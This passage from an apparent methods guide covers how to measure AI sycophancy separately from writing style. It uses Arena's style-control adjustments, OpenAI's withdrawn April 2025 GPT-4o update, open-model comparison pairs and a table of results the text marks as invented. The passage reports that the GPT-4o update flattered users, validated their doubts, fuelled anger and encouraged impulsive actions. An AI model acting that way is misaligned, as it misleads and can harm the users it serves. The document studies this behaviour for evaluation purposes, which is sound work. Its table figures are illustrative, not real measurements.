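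According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, style control was still the default view of the site's text leaderboard in late October 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site, now called Arena, switched its search leaderboard back to the unadjusted method in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. The team should therefore avoid using style coefficients estimated on another task.

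In May 2026, Arena began correcting for two further biases in votes collected during ongoing chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. An adjustment can remove only the influences someone has thought to include, and Arena was still finding new ones after years of running the site.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

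OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 allows a comparison between two versions of a model from almost the same time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A classifier that responds only to compliments would measure a small part of the difference between the versions.

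OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process at the time, so no sycophancy score could have blocked the update. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler asked what such a test would have shown. No sycophancy metric seems to have been publicly validated on this exact pair. The ELEPHANT benchmark for social sycophancy included GPT-4o, but Fanatical Futurist (2025) reports that it was an earlier version than the one OpenAI later called too sycophantic.

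The two models in the pair also differ in more than sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the update as an attempt to improve the model's default personality. Before release, some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. A gap in the classifier's scores could therefore come from the change in tone.

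The restored version may not be a good example of low sycophancy either. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". If the problem began one update earlier, both versions might be fairly sycophantic.

The date of a conversation also matters because, for about a day, some users had the updated model with the revised system prompt. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the revision removed an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Saved conversations from those few days could come from any of three configurations, and people outside OpenAI can't easily make new ones because the company withdrew the update.

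Using models that anyone can download avoids the problem of access. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share a base model but differ in later training. Sycophantic agreement fell roughly tenfold from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3. In another pair, other developers trained Mistral 7B further to make Zephyr 7B, which was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original.

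These two pairs are most useful together, because the later model was less sycophantic in one and more sycophantic in the other. A classifier that gave newer prose lower scores regardless of sycophancy would rank the Mistral pair in the wrong order. But the pairs concern agreement rather than praise, and the later training may also have changed style.

The team should record the exact version and date of every model it tests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its results for GPT-5, collected through the developer interface in October 2025, with another group's results from August. GPT-5's behaviour had reversed, while GPT-4o's was about the same. The stable GPT-4o results make a general difference in testing a less likely explanation, but they don't establish why GPT-5's behaviour changed.

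### When removing style removes the trait

All these methods can over-adjust, removing some of the trait along with the style. This can happen even with instrument A, which doesn't respond to style. Suppose the team pools the eras and regresses A's scores on style. Because sycophancy and style both fell by 2 units, the regression gives a slope of 0.5. Adjusting for style then reduces A's gap from 2 to 1, although style caused none of the gap.

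Estimating the slope within each era avoids this mistake. The slope for A is then zero, so the gap stays at 2. For B, the adjustment removes the whole gap. For C, it reduces the gap from 2.83 to 1.41, which is the part due to sycophancy. The version of LMSYS's method with a separate term for each model similarly estimates the effect of style from differences among answers by the same model.

But separate estimates do not help if style and sycophancy are linked within an era. Praise adds words, so more sycophantic answers may be longer. If the correlation between sycophancy and length were 0.5 within each era, A's slope would be 0.5 again, and adjusting for length would wrongly halve its gap.

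Whether a feature counts as style also depends on the definition of sycophancy, and experts disagree about that. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026). Most recognised explicit flattery as sycophantic, but they were divided about deference conveyed through tone, softened feedback or avoidance of criticism. If a team counts softened feedback as sycophancy, adjusting for hedged language would remove part of the trait it is trying to measure.

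Changing the definition of a behaviour can reverse how models rank on it. Ye and colleagues report that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. SycEval tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, while ELEPHANT tests validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in open-ended advice. If the two benchmarks measure different behaviours, no statistical adjustment would reconcile these results.

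Arena's *Sentiment Control* shows how the same feature can be a nuisance in one measurement and part of the trait in another. Arena added emojis and emotional tone to its style features after noticing that recent models seemed more expressive. In the adjusted rankings, Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Answers in Arena's "very positive" category, which covers extremely enthusiastic and highly encouraging answers, beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for that enthusiasm makes sense when comparing how useful models' information is, but a team measuring sycophancy would lose much of what it wants to detect.

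Style and sycophancy can also share a cause. Ye and colleagues cite research finding that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them substantially more sycophantic. If developers reversed that training, warmth and sycophancy would both fall, and adjusting for warmth would hide a real drop in sycophancy.

Measuring warmth separately is often better than subtracting it. *FIGS* criticises ELEPHANT for sometimes counting warranted warmth as sycophancy, and gives each conversation two scores, one for sycophancy and one for how well the model acknowledges the user's feelings. In one of its examples, friends have just humiliated a user who believes the earth is flat. A model can sympathise about the humiliation and still say the earth is round. With two scores, a team can see whether a new model has stopped giving in to users or has merely become colder.

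Before looking at scores, the team should decide which features are style under its own definition, which belong to sycophancy, and which are disputed. For example, it might adjust for headings but not for praise, and report results with and without an adjustment for exclamation marks.

### Taking the classifier through the tests

The team now applies the tests to its classifier, which scored the 2024 models 15 points higher than the 2026 models. The table shows invented results for each step, alongside the result that would have counted against the classifier.

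| Test | Result | What would have counted against the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed design | Flattering answers score 18 points above candid ones in the older models and 16 in the newer. At equal human ratings, the eras differ by 5. | Little difference between flattering and candid answers in either era, or a gap of about 15 between eras at equal ratings |
| Rewriting | Changing the era's style moves scores by 4 points, and adding flattery moves them by 17. | Style moves scores about as much as flattery does |
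| Style-only baseline | Within an era, the classifier's scores correlate 0.55 with human ratings and 0.25 with the baseline. | A higher correlation with the baseline than with human ratings |
| Omitted developers and eras | The correlation with human ratings is 0.45. | A correlation near zero |
| Neutral prompts | The 2024 models score 4 points higher. | A gap close to 15 points |
| Regression | The gap falls from 15 points to 10. | The gap disappears, but the same adjustment leaves the gap in human ratings intact |
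| Natural pairs | The withdrawn GPT-4o scores above the restored version, Llama 3.1 above Llama 3.3, and Zephyr above Mistral. | The lower score goes to the newer model in every pair, including Zephyr |

The crossed design, rewriting, neutral prompts and regression all give an effect of style of about 4 or 5 points. Each method can go wrong in a different way, so their agreement is better evidence than any single result. If rewriting had given 12 points and neutral prompts 4, the team should first have checked whether the rewrites changed the flattery as well as the style.

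Some failures would be more serious than others. If adding flattery didn't raise the score, the classifier would not be measuring flattery, and the team could skip the remaining tests. A poor result for one omitted developer might only mean that the team shouldn't use the classifier on that developer's models. If the classifier put only the GPT-4o pair in the wrong order, the problem might be with the restored version, because nobody has established how sycophantic it was.
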